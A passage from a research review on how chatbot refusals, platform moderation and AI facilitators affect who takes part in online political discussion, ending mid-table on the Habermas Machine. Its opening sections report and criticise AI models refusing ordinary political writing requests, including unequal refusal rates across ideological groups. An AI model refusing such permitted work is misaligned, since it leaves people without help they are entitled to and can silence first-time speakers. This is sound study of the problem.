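Developers run their own tests. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The tasks included persuasive essays, arguments and jokes, so the test is more relevant to someone drafting a speech than one that asks for the chatbot's opinion. Grok 4 refused almost no requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% and Llama 4 Maverick refused 9%. Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers, but Anthropic got broadly similar results when it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5.

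*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives refusal rates for newer models: 1% for GPT-5.5, 3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Grok 4.3. The paper's training method cut one model's refusals from 4% to zero and raised its score for treating the two sides alike from 82% to 98%, so a developer can reduce refusals without favouring one side. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its later models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

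Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports a similar claim from OpenAI, that GPT-5 showed less political bias than the company's earlier models. But a model with a low bias score may still refuse requests, and a test can miss those refusals because of the topics it covers. Anthropic's test concentrated on American politics. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, which used cities such as Washington and Atlanta to represent a foreign democracy, American models refused no requests set there, so a test limited to American subjects would have missed nearly all of their refusals.

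Developers have reasons to refuse some political requests. Anthropic has trained Claude since early 2024 not to produce "rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views", or material for propaganda, political advertisements and ideological targeting. A system that talks to millions of people could influence an election in a way that no single speechwriter could. Timoneda adds a commercial reason, because journalists or opponents can quote a direct answer on abortion as the company's own position.

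The concern about mass persuasion is reasonable, but refusal is a blunt response because a request for one letter to a councillor looks the same as a request for the first of a thousand letters signed with invented names. If the chatbot judges only the text, it has to help both senders or refuse both. Anthropic's own aims conflict here, because the company also wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints when asked. A tenant's speech meant to persuade the council is both political rhetoric and an ordinary use of her right to speak.

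### From a refusal to a missing comment

None of these studies followed people after a refusal, so they did not measure the effect on participation. Research on AI-written political posts can miss this effect too. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked models to edit or draft social media posts and removed the refusals before analysing the results. That was sensible for a study of how AI changes a text, but it leaves out people who would have received no text.

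If a chatbot refuses 3% of requests for help with a comment, the refusals directly stop at most 3% of the people who ask from commenting. The real figure is probably lower, since people can rephrase the request, switch chatbots or write without help. Unequal refusals matter more. If 1,000 people in each group asked for help, Llama 4 Scout would, at its current rates, refuse 135 in the conservative group and 31 in the comparison group. If one in five of those refused then stayed silent, the conservative group would lose 27 speakers and the comparison group about 6, though nobody knows whether one in five is realistic. A confident writer might ignore a refusal that would convince a first-time speaker that her opinion is improper. Penney's theory of conformity would predict this second effect from a personal warning.

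An experiment could test whether a chatbot's refusals or omissions change who comments on a local consultation and what they say. Before a real consultation, researchers could recruit residents, including people who have never commented on one, and randomly divide them into four groups. One group would have no chatbot, and another would have a helpful one. The third group's chatbot would refuse the first request for help with a comment, and the fourth group's would help but leave out a strong argument for the user's side. The researchers would then record who submitted comments, how many each person wrote and which arguments they used. They would ask people who didn't comment whether they had looked for help elsewhere or given up.

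The experiment needs the group without a chatbot to show whether a refusal discourages people from commenting or only withholds a benefit. If it discourages them, they would submit comments less often than people who had no chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% submitting with a helpful chatbot to 25% after a refusal, the researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group. After recording the first results, they should tell participants what they did and offer proper help before the consultation closes, so that the experiment doesn't deprive anyone of a say in the decision.

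## Field experiments on live platforms: what moderation does to participation

To find out whether moderation makes people post less, researchers have to compare people whose posts a platform removed with similar people whose posts stayed up. A simple randomized experiment would mean leaving some abuse online on purpose, which could harm its targets. Researchers have worked around this by reporting posts at random, comparing comments on either side of a removal threshold, hiding posts in people's browsers and setting up their own communities.

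### What writers do after a removal

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used Facebook's moderation thresholds as a natural experiment. A classifier scored comments from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from readers unless they changed a setting. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and sent the writer a warning. Comments just above and just below a threshold are much alike, so if their writers behave differently afterwards, the intervention is probably the reason.

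The score did not settle every case. A user's report could bring down a low-scoring comment, and another system could spare a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore used a method called fuzzy regression discontinuity, which divides one jump at the threshold by another:

effect of deletion = (change in later behaviour at the threshold) / (change in the chance of deletion at the threshold).

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduced later comments by an average of two, the estimated effect would be four fewer comments per deletion.

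The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million American adults in the summer of 2022. People with no recent violations whose comments scored just under the deletion threshold wrote about 13 posts and comments in the following week. Deletion reduced that by 4.6, or about a third. The table shows the estimates for this group over longer periods, each counted from the day of the deletion.

| Days | Change in posts and comments | 95% confidence interval | Change in number of later comments hidden or deleted |
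|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 | −0.12 |
| 14 | −5.7 | −9.3 to −2.2 | −0.14 |
| 21 | −4.0 | −9.4 to 1.5 | −0.20 |
| 28 | −2.0 | −10.1 to 6.1 | −0.19 |

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. The deterrent effect on rule-breaking is well supported, since the fall in violations lasted the full four weeks. The effect on commenting is less certain, because the 28-day estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of ten comments per person to a gain of six, and it covers far fewer people than the seven-day estimate. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, had an estimated loss of about ten comments after 28 days, but that figure is even less precise.

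Deletion had a chilling effect in the first week. It reduced the average writer's output by 4.6 posts and comments but prevented only 0.12 interventions by Facebook, so Facebook would have left alone nearly everything that people held back. Some of them may have dropped the argument they were having.

Hiding comments had no detectable effect on their writers' later behavior. Because Facebook normally hid comments that scored just under the deletion threshold, the deletion estimates mainly measure the added effect of complete removal and a warning. The difference between hiding and deletion fits Penney's view that a message addressed to one person deters more than a general rule. It fits Schauer's account equally well, because writers who don't know they were penalized have no reason to fear another penalty.

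In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) found no sign that moderation silenced writers on Twitter. He collected 6,000 tweets, each from a different user, that contained slurs about disability or denied the Holocaust, and reported a random half of them to Twitter the day after they appeared. Reporting made Twitter 66% more likely to remove a tweet within three weeks. The writers' activity, estimated from their tweets and likes, rose by 7.5%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The hateful share of their tweets hardly changed.

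This is weak evidence about how a removal affects the person whose tweet is removed. The 66% increase in removals was only 1.4 percentage points, from roughly 2.1% of tweets to 3.5%, or about 42 extra removals among the 3,000 reported tweets. If all 42 writers had stopped tweeting, average activity would have fallen by only 1.4%. Twitter also told Jiménez-Durán that it had found violations by another 6.6% of the reported accounts, though he could see no sanction against them. They may have received a milder penalty, such as a temporary lock. Even counting these accounts, he knew of removals or possible penalties for only about one in ten of the people he reported. The true share is probably higher because Twitter did not always send him updates.

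Twitter users greatly overestimated the risk of a penalty. In a survey of 3,000 American users, Jiménez-Durán found that the median respondent thought Twitter acted against 36% of hateful tweets. The true figure was 3.6% if a tweet counted as hateful when most annotators said so, or 9.1% if all of them had to agree. Schauer's calculation depends on the risk users perceive rather than the true one. Jiménez-Durán then told each respondent one of the two true figures. Those who saw the higher figure wanted almost the same payment to give up social media for a week as those who saw the lower one ($33.6 compared with $33.7). These payments measure how much respondents valued social media, but they don't show how freely they posted.

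The explanation that comes with a removal may matter too. In Reddit data analysed by Zhou and colleagues, longer explanations and direct personal address were associated with less repeated rule-breaking after routine violations, but could backfire after serious ones. Only 33 of the 480 statistical interactions of this kind that they tested remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Their method also relied on public messages that named the user, so it missed people whose posts were removed without explanation.

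### What happens to the people around a removed comment

Jiménez-Durán's experiment gives the most direct support for the idea that moderation can bring people back. Most of the tweets he collected replied to or quoted someone else. When he reported a tweet, the person it was aimed at spent about 10% more time on Twitter over the next three weeks, or ten extra minutes a week. The increase was 13.4% when human annotators judged the tweet to be an attack rather than, for example, banter between friends. The targets of abuse became more active and the people who posted it did not become less active, as *Fear and Free Speech* would predict.

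The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, which is hard to explain. If only the people whose attackers had a tweet removed benefited, each of them would have had to increase their activity by about 700% to raise the average by 10%. If the hidden sanctions also helped, those who benefited would still have had to more than double their activity. Perhaps Twitter acted against more of the reported accounts than it disclosed, or chance inflated the estimate.

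Disability slurs made up 98% of the sample. Jiménez-Durán chose them because minorities have reclaimed most other slurs, which had produced many false positives in a pilot study. His experiment therefore leaves out many of the posts that platforms are most likely to remove by mistake.

On Facebook, deleting one comment in a thread with 20 or fewer comments led to 13 fewer comments afterwards, compared with an average of about 28 in threads where a comment had scored just under the deletion threshold. Other users accounted for 7.4 of those 13 comments, and Facebook would have hidden or deleted about 0.9 of the 7.4. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues interpret the fall in violations as a sign that deletion stopped conversations from derailing, but deletion also led other users to write six or seven fewer permitted comments.

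Fear is unlikely to explain the missing replies, because Facebook left no trace of the deleted comment and other users couldn't have known about it. They had nothing to reply to. A threat under a post about a new mosque might draw a dozen angry replies, all within the rules, and nobody would write them if software deleted the threat at once. The discussion would be shorter, but not necessarily worse or less open. The study counts comments rather than commenters, so the missing replies could have come from seven people or from one person in a long quarrel. In threads with more than 20 comments, the estimates were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

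The Twitter and Facebook results are compatible. Jiménez-Durán followed the targets of abuse across Twitter for three weeks, while the Facebook analysis covered everyone else in a single thread. A woman who no longer has to defend herself in one thread may write less there and more elsewhere.

### Hiding toxic posts from readers

Removing a post affects its writer, who may receive a warning, and its readers, who no longer see it. To isolate the effect on readers, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group, without notice and without any penalty for the people who had written them. The researchers set a strict threshold, meant to catch anything that three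 in ten annotators would call toxic, and the extension hid 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen.

These users became slightly less active, whereas they should have become more active if toxicity mainly frightened people into silence. An index that combined time spent, reactions, posts and several other measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect, and time on Facebook fell by 9%. Users spent 22% more time on other websites, particularly social media sites such as Reddit where the extension hid nothing. The average toxicity of their own contributions fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

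A companion survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests why engagement fell. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for it. There was some evidence that they would also want more money to read hateful posts in future. People may click on toxic posts they would rather not have seen, so a fall in activity doesn't necessarily mean that they are worse off or feel less free to speak.

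The experiment is a limited test of whether a calmer feed would encourage people who rarely post to post more. The participants were heavy desktop users, recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements. The extension changed only what each participant saw. Someone who posted something controversial could still attract abuse that everyone else in the thread could read, even if the extension hid it from them. A platform that removed the same posts for everyone might have a different effect.

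### Six communities on Reddit

To study both silent and active members, Oswald and colleagues recruited people before they had become either. They recruited 520 Americans through advertisements on Reddit and randomly assigned them to six private communities of about 87 members each. Over four weeks in June and July 2024, the researchers posted 20 political statements in each community, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Members discussed the statements and answered a weekly survey.

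Two communities had no intervention. In another two, members earned $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40. In the last two, members received reminders to stay civil and on topic, and the researchers switched on Reddit's spam filter and its automatic controls on who can comment. The researchers' only manual moderation was to exclude one participant for posting illegal content.

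331 people wrote 5,819 comments, and 189 wrote none. Of those 189, the researchers excluded 97 who had also ignored the weekly surveys, because they had probably lost interest in the study. That left 92 lurkers for the comparison. The analysis estimated what predicted whether a person wrote anything and, among those who did, what predicted how much they wrote.

People who found the discussion toxic, disrespectful or polarised were more likely to stay silent, but among those who did write, the same perceptions predicted more comments. Feeling far from the group's opinion also predicted more comments among those who wrote. The spiral of silence theory predicts the opposite, though most participants were liberals who largely agreed with one another. A hostile forum could therefore look busy because its regulars enjoy the conflict, while others read a few comments and leave.

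These perceptions partly reflected temperament. How toxic members thought their community was correlated at only 0.15 with how toxic its comments scored on Perspective. When the researchers removed the part of each person's perception that the scores could explain, the rest still predicted both silence and heavy posting. But nobody randomly assigned the perceptions, and the surveys measured them while the discussion was going on. Someone who writes 50 combative comments will receive combative replies, and may rate the group as toxic for that reason.

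Payment was randomly assigned, and it made participation more equal. Oswald and colleagues found a significantly lower Gini coefficient in the paid communities than in the control group. The overall figures allow a rough estimate of inequality across all six communities. Active members wrote 17.6 comments on average, with a standard deviation of 19. This is close to an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean and whose Gini coefficient is 0.5. Including the 189 people who wrote nothing raises the estimate to about 0.68.

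The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* describes the reduction from payment as only moderate. That is a modest effect for up to $40 a person, especially as the scheme was well designed. It paid $2 for the first comment of the day and nothing for a second, so it rewarded people for taking part and not for writing more. Payment did not make comments shorter or more toxic, as it might have if people had written hurriedly to collect the money.

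The reminders and filter did not reduce inequality or toxicity. Some accounts of the experiment get this wrong, including *New Paper* (2025), a news item from TU Dresden, one of the researchers' universities, which says that reminders to stay civil "unexpectedly increased toxicity". The abstract of an earlier version, *A Collective Field Experiment Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions*, also reported an increase. The published analysis, which accounts for the fact that comments in the same community tend to be similar, found no significant effect.

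That adjustment matters because each condition had only two communities. One quarrelsome member could make a whole community more hostile, and it is hard to tell that from an effect of the reminders. The same problem weakens the result on payment, but less so because payment affects each member's own incentives. Toxicity was also very low from the start, averaging 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the reminders had little room to reduce it.

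In a larger field experiment, displaying the rules did bring in new people. J. Nathan Matias worked with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit community for discussing research, to pin a comment containing the rules to the top of some threads and not others. His first analysis, of 29 days of discussions, found that pinning the rules increased the number of newcomers' comments by 38% and made those comments 7.3 percentage points more likely to comply. Matias published the full study, of 2,190 discussions, in 2019. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Blessing or a Curse?*, summarise it as showing that visible rules reduce harassment and unruly behaviour.

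Schauer's theory can explain the increase, because clear rules make a penalty easier to avoid. Penney's can too, because newcomers learn from the pinned comment what is normal in the community. But the first analysis also found that the rules had opposite effects in question-and-answer sessions with prominent scientists and in ordinary threads, so the same notice can encourage newcomers in one setting and put them off in another. Rules may also have more effect in a community where moderators enforce them than in one where researchers only post reminders.

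Approval from other users might encourage people to post at a lower cost than paying them. In the six communities, members whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes wrote more the next day. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) used 11 million Reddit posts from four months to compare users who had received positive feedback with similar users who had not. Those who had received it made 2% more posts per day and had 2% fewer posts removed. Feedback wasn't randomly assigned in either case, and people who write well or care about the subject may attract praise and keep posting anyway. Feedback also reaches only people who have already posted, so it can't explain why a lurker writes a first comment.

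### When a whole platform changes its rules

On 20 December 2021, Beijing's internet regulator told Zhihu, China's largest question-and-answer site, to clean up its content. The same day, Zhihu switched off comments across the site and hid the existing ones, without explaining why. Comments came back a week later, after further moderation that Zhihu never described. Users could still post answers throughout, so Zhang and colleagues could examine whether moderating comments affected answers.

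The researchers followed 7,969 questions posted in the week before the shutdown and compared them with 7,970 questions from the same topics three months earlier. They report that users posted 2.1% fewer answers during the shutdown and 4% fewer in the three weeks afterwards. The later answers were longer, more specific and more like one another, and they received more upvotes each, which the researchers treat as a sign of quality. The number of ordinary answers fell, while the number of harmful ones did not change significantly.

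Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a chilling effect, and the growing similarity of the answers is close to what Penney's theory predicts. People kept writing but took fewer risks. The decline continued after comments returned, so the lack of responses can't be the only reason people answered less. The effect was also stronger on social questions than on professional ones, which fits a chilling effect because opinions are riskier to share than technical advice.

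The comparison has some weaknesses. Late December and January differ from September, although the result held when the researchers used questions from one month earlier. Upvotes may have risen partly because fewer answers competed for them. Harmful answers may have been too rare for the study to detect a fall. The percentages are also unreliable. Most questions received no new answer on most days, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers must have added a constant to the counts before taking logarithms. When most counts are zero, a change in the resulting logarithm is not a simple percentage change, and the true proportional fall could have been well above 4%.

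A week without comments, at a government's request, is also very different from everyday automated moderation. The users who wrote less had probably broken no rule and received no notice. They had seen a sudden, unexplained penalty applied to everyone, which creates the kind of uncertainty that Schauer thought would deter lawful speech.

Researchers face a similar problem when a large platform loosens its rules, or hands more decisions to AI, for all its users at once. They can only compare the platform with itself in an earlier period, when the news and some of the users were different. Zhou and colleagues use data that run to the end of 2025, but they compare bots with human moderators, not Reddit before and after a policy change.

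The Facebook method avoids this difficulty because it compares people on the same platform at the same time. A platform could repeat the analysis after each change to check whether deletions had begun to silence more people. But the method requires a score and a threshold. If a language model applies the policy and outputs only "allowed" or "not allowed", there is no way to identify the posts close to the threshold for comparison, so a platform that wants to measure its effects should have the model output a score as well.

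### Whom the averages hide

Moderation can have zero average effect on the number of comments even when it makes some people leave a discussion. Suppose 100 people each write 13 comments a week, and a platform deletes one comment from each of them. If ten people then leave for good and the other 90 each write about 1.4 more comments a week, the total is still 1,300, so the average effect is zero.

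Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report the average number of comments, but not how many people stopped commenting. Jiménez-Durán found no evidence that people deleted or locked their accounts after he reported them, but people can stop posting without closing an account.

An average could hide the effect of mistaken deletions in the same way. The Facebook estimates combine people who made threats with people whose comments the classifier misread, and only the second group is relevant to whether moderation chills permitted speech. A person who wrote 13 posts and comments a week would write 52 in four weeks. If 5% of the deletions were mistakes and each of those writers stopped posting and commenting entirely, the average would fall by 2.6. The 28-day estimate was a fall of 2.0, with a margin of error of about eight either way, so the study could not have detected such a drop and does not show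 that one occurred.

Moderation may also benefit some members of a group and harm others. Jiménez-Durán's survey found that minorities experienced more harassment on Twitter and that Twitter was more likely to sanction them. If moderation brought some of them back and drove others away, the average effect on the group's participation could be close to zero.

People who seldom post are missing from most of this evidence, because only people who post can have a comment deleted. The first-time offenders on Facebook were writing almost two posts or comments a day, far more than most users. Someone whose first political comment is deleted may react quite differently from someone who has written hundreds.

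A platform could answer much of this with data it already has. Human reviewers could recheck a random sample of comments deleted just above the threshold to find those that broke no rule. The platform could then restore those comments and count how many of their writers posted again within three months, separating newcomers from regulars. Restoring a comment and apologising might itself bring people back, so the platform should also count how many had already stopped posting before the recheck.

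## Experiments with AI facilitators and AI participants in group discussion

Researchers have tested AI facilitators and AI participants mostly in small groups of strangers who signed up for a short paid study, so the results mainly concern people who had already agreed to talk.

### A bot that adds missing arguments

For *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Valeria Vuk, Cristina Sarasua and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich built ArgumentBot, which was designed to raise points that a group has overlooked. They asked 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society across Europe whether healthcare should use AI, and listed the arguments in the replies. Groups of four or five people in the UK then discussed the same question by text for ten minutes.

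After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list and picked at random an argument that nobody had made. The bot posted it as a question ("Have you considered reliability?") with a short explanation the researchers had written in advance. It did not ask anyone to respond.

The researchers ran the experiment with 1,786 people in July 2024 and another 2,611 that December. They varied the bot's label, and in December some labels disclosed that it was an AI. GPT-4o then counted how many different arguments from the list each group made, excluding the bot's messages. The table shows the averages.

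| Bot's label | July 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | – | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | – | 16.6 |

Groups with a moderator bot made 8% to 13% more arguments than groups without a bot. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, individual members made significantly more arguments in July but not in December. The moderator bot's stronger effect may not be due to its title, because the software also highlighted its messages in orange.

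The bot supplied three arguments, and the number of arguments that group members made rose by at most two. Because agreeing with an argument counted as making it, the whole gain could have come from people responding to the bot's points. The groups heard more arguments either way, but the bot may not have drawn out opinions that quiet members already held.

Labelling the bot as an AI made no significant difference, which is encouraging for platforms that have to disclose their bots. But the December experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The undisclosed moderator added 2.0 arguments per group and the disclosed one added 1.2. That gap could be due to chance, or disclosure could remove part of the benefit.

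Vuk and colleagues also expected the bot to make participation more even. They report that it didn't, but their measure could hardly have detected a change, so the bot's effect on evenness is still unknown. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average and compared these ratios between conditions. If five people write four comments each, every ratio is 1. If one person writes 16 comments and the others write one each, the ratios are 4, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which also average 1. The same is true of every group, however uneven, so the difference between conditions will always be close to zero. The Gini coefficient would be 0 for the first group and 0.6 for the second.

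In the December experiment, people in groups with the bot felt that members had less opportunity to contribute, whatever the bot's label. Under three of the four labels, they also felt that the discussion was less representative. The significant differences were between 0.12 and 0.20 standard deviations. A difference of 0.20 means that the average person in a group with the bot gave a lower rating than about 58% of people in groups without it. The July experiment found no effect on perceived opportunity and smaller effects on perceived representation.

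Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's points took up time in a short discussion and didn't always fit what people were talking about. They also note that their list contained expert and mainstream arguments but no fringe opinions. ArgumentBot supplies arguments missing from a discussion but doesn't represent the people missing from it. For example, it might raise a concern about disabled patients, but one that an expert thought of. For a bot to speak for an absent group, a forum would need to get the arguments from members of that group, and they still wouldn't be there to answer a reply.

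### When well-supported comments discourage others

AI-written comments tend to be polished and full of facts, which could make other people less willing to comment. Schäfer, Müller and Ziegele (2022), in *The double-edged sword of online deliberation*, tested this possibility with comments written by people. In two experiments, 368 and 854 internet users in German-speaking countries read a news post followed by ten comments. Some saw only opinions, such as a fear of falling ill from diesel fumes, while others saw similar comments backed by evidence, for instance from Germany's environment agency. Both groups then rated how much they would like to join the discussion.

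The evidence had two opposing effects on readers' willingness to comment. Readers learned from it and felt better informed, and those who felt better informed were more willing to comment. But readers also compared themselves with the commenters and felt less knowledgeable. In the first experiment's statistical model, comparison lowered willingness by 0.07 points on a seven-point scale, and learning raised it by 0.02 points.

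Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the two effects cancel out, but the figures don't quite support that. The effects add up to a fall of 0.05 points, while the measured overall difference was a rise of 0.10, which was not statistically significant. Chance or some other influence must account for the gap. In the second experiment, the overall difference was almost zero for both topics, insect decline and artificial sweeteners.

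Evidence therefore seems to make little difference to how many people want to comment, though it could change which people do. For example, a factual discussion might appeal to confident readers but put off unsure ones. The participants were also unusually well educated, so the experiments may have missed many of the people most likely to feel outclassed.

Disclosure might matter here because people who know that a comment comes from software may not compare themselves with it, just as few people feel bad at arithmetic for being slower than a calculator. An undisclosed bot on a live forum would make other members seem better informed than they are.

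### Prompting quiet members

An AI facilitator can also ask quiet members to speak. Alsobay and colleagues tested this with 1,475 people, mostly in groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member received a different selection of facts. Every selection made the same city look best, but another city was better when all the facts were combined, so a group could choose the wrong city if a member kept quiet.

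Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, and others had a human or an AI facilitator. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Both facilitators had instructions to make sure the group heard from everyone and to track the pros and cons.

Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with an AI facilitator, compared with 47% of those with a human facilitator, 44% with the single message and 39% with no help. With about 70 groups of each kind, the AI's advantage over no help is fairly convincing, but its lead over the human facilitators could be due to chance. The human facilitators were also ordinary recruits rather than professionals.

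AI-led groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, without sending more messages. The largest contribution by any one member did not change, so the AI seems to have brought in quieter people without holding back the most active ones. The groups' decisions did not improve. Among AI-led groups, 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator, a difference that could be due to chance.

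The task suited this kind of prompting because every member held useful information and could easily answer a message such as "Red, we haven't heard from you." Someone who is quiet in an argument about immigration may have nothing to add or may fear the reaction, and a public prompt could embarrass them. The researchers also excluded any group in which a member sent no messages, so the experiment does not show whether an AI can get a completely silent member to speak.

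Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found no improvement in how evenly people participated when an AI facilitated in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. In their main experiment, 675 people in groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation among three charities. Each group did this once without an AI, once with an AI that summarised the discussion and once with an AI that looked for problems such as low engagement or hasty agreement. The variance in the number of messages per member, which is higher when participation is less even, was 2.2 without an AI, 2.4 with the AI that summarised and 2.1 with the AI that looked for problems.

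Yet participants who preferred an AI facilitator often said that it made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too harsh, because people can feel included when someone acknowledges what they said, even if they don't say more. There was also little inequality to correct, since members sent an average of about five messages each and typically differed from that by only one or two. The problem-spotting AI mostly responded to weak reasoning or early agreement, so it may have done less to address silence than the AI in the city experiment.

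An AI facilitator can also take up much of a discussion. Human members sent an average of 15 messages per discussion without an AI and 14 with one. In a smaller experiment with a basic prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 540 words in five minutes while the three people together wrote 116, so the AI produced 82% of the text. Participants preferred Gemini and the equally wordy GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less than half as much. People in Claude's groups sent slightly more messages. A company that chose its facilitator by user ratings could therefore end up with one that leads people to contribute less.

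The facilitators also affected how groups divided their budgets. Groups with the problem-spotter gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of their budget than groups without an AI, and groups with the summariser gave it 3.8 points less. Based on the transcripts, the researchers suggest that the AI made members' proposals, including unusual ones, seem more legitimate by restating them. They had not planned this analysis in advance and looked at nine charities, so the result needs replication. If it holds, a facilitator that only summarises can still amplify one member's opinion.

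### An automated moderator for real deliberations

Stanford University's automated moderator has run longer and more formal discussions. Researchers there built it for Deliberative Polling, in which people answer a survey before and after discussing an issue in groups. According to Stanford HAI, the organisers hoped to run hundreds of thousands of groups at once and could not have trained enough human moderators.

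The moderator manages a video call by keeping a queue of speakers, nudging people to speak and moving the group through its agenda. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of mass online deliberation, adds that the software transcribes speech as people talk and checks it for offensive content. The queue is a simple rule that needs no AI, so if the system helps, its more advanced parts may not be the reason.

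Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, evaluated the platform with surveys and measurements from a Japanese Deliberative Poll. The platform performed about as well as an earlier in-person deliberation with human moderators on a very similar topic. This is useful evidence from a real exercise, but the two deliberations differed in more than their moderators. For example, video might make some people more reserved while the queue makes it easier for them to get a turn, and these effects could offset each other. To isolate the moderator's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign groups on the same platform to human or automated moderation.

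The Stanford system also avoids the wordiness of the DeepMind facilitators. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), the system's designers describe a platform for groups of ideally 8 to 15 people, with no moderator character so that members take charge of the discussion themselves. A button or a short nudge can offer someone a turn, whereas the AI's messages in the city experiment averaged 79 words.

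### Women's contributions in Afghan debates

Equal turn-taking among individuals can hide inequality between groups such as men and women. In *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* (2023), Hadfi, Okuhara and colleagues studied 240 Afghans who discussed the Taliban's capture of Kabul in August 2021. They debated in groups of four that were all women, all men or mixed. Some groups also included a software agent, and the researchers did not disclose in advance what it was.

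The agent was simpler than today's chatbots. A classifier labeled each message as an issue, an idea, or an argument for or against something, and fixed rules then produced a reply. For example, if someone proposed an idea without a reason, the agent might ask for one.

Women in women-only groups produced clearly more ideas when the agent was present. The evidence that the agent helps is weaker in mixed groups, where women are more likely to hold back. Hadfi and colleagues had programmed it to respond more favourably to women in mixed groups, and these women tended to exchange more replies with other members. But they made fewer arguments, both for and against, than women in women-only groups with the agent. The researchers report no significant rise in women's ideas or arguments when the agent joined a mixed group.

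The experiment therefore gives more support to encouraging women in a space of their own than to using software to overcome male dominance in a shared one. The study is also small, since sixty groups divided among six arrangements would leave only about ten in each. The participants were 20 to 30 years old, had been to college and wrote in English, and the researchers chose them partly for their scores on a knowledge test. Only 23% of Afghan women could read in 2021, so most of the women with the least access to public debate could not have taken part.

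### Help with wording

AI can also help people write their messages without joining the discussion itself. In an October 2022 experiment reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, the language model GPT-3 regularly offered one person three ways to reword a message before sending it. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third was simply more polite. People could choose a suggestion, edit it or send their original message, and they accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

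The partners of people who received this help rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect their opponents' right to express and promote their views. Neither person's opinion on gun laws changed more than in ordinary conversations. The researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again almost three months later.

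The experiment did not test whether the assistant would bring in new speakers, because everyone in it had already agreed to talk. It does offer some indirect evidence on whether the assistant kept people talking. Only 44% of participants were in conversations that reached the intended length. Part of Argyle and colleagues' analysis assumes that the suggestions did not affect how long people stayed, and their checks supported this. If the assumption is right, politer messages improved the conversation but did not make it longer.

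The pairs also had no audience. In the Reddit communities that Oswald and colleagues set up, people who found the discussion toxic were more likely to stay silent. Politer exchanges might encourage such readers to join in, but an experiment on private, two-person conversations can't test that.

Translation and help with grammar could do more for people who are left out. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025), a survey of research, suggests that language models could translate discussions for marginalised groups and help them phrase their opinions. This could help people who are too unsure of their English to start writing. The gun-law assistant couldn't help them because it made suggestions only after somebody had typed a message of more than four words.

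### Whether minority views survive in a group statement

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, replaces conversation with a series of written statements. Up to five people each privately write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The group members then criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts and selects revised versions in the same way.

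In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss the AI mediation system they helped to build. In the original experiments, people endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The procedure ensures that everyone contributes a written opinion, but a member's opinion can still have no influence on the final statement.

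The system can use a voting rule called the Schulze method. If one draft would beat every other draft in a head-to-head vote, that draft wins. Suppose four members want to lower the voting age and one objects that 16-year-olds know too little about politics. Draft X supports the change, while Draft Y supports it but calls for better political education first. The predicted agreement scores, out of 7, are as follows.

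| | Each of the four supporters | The objector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
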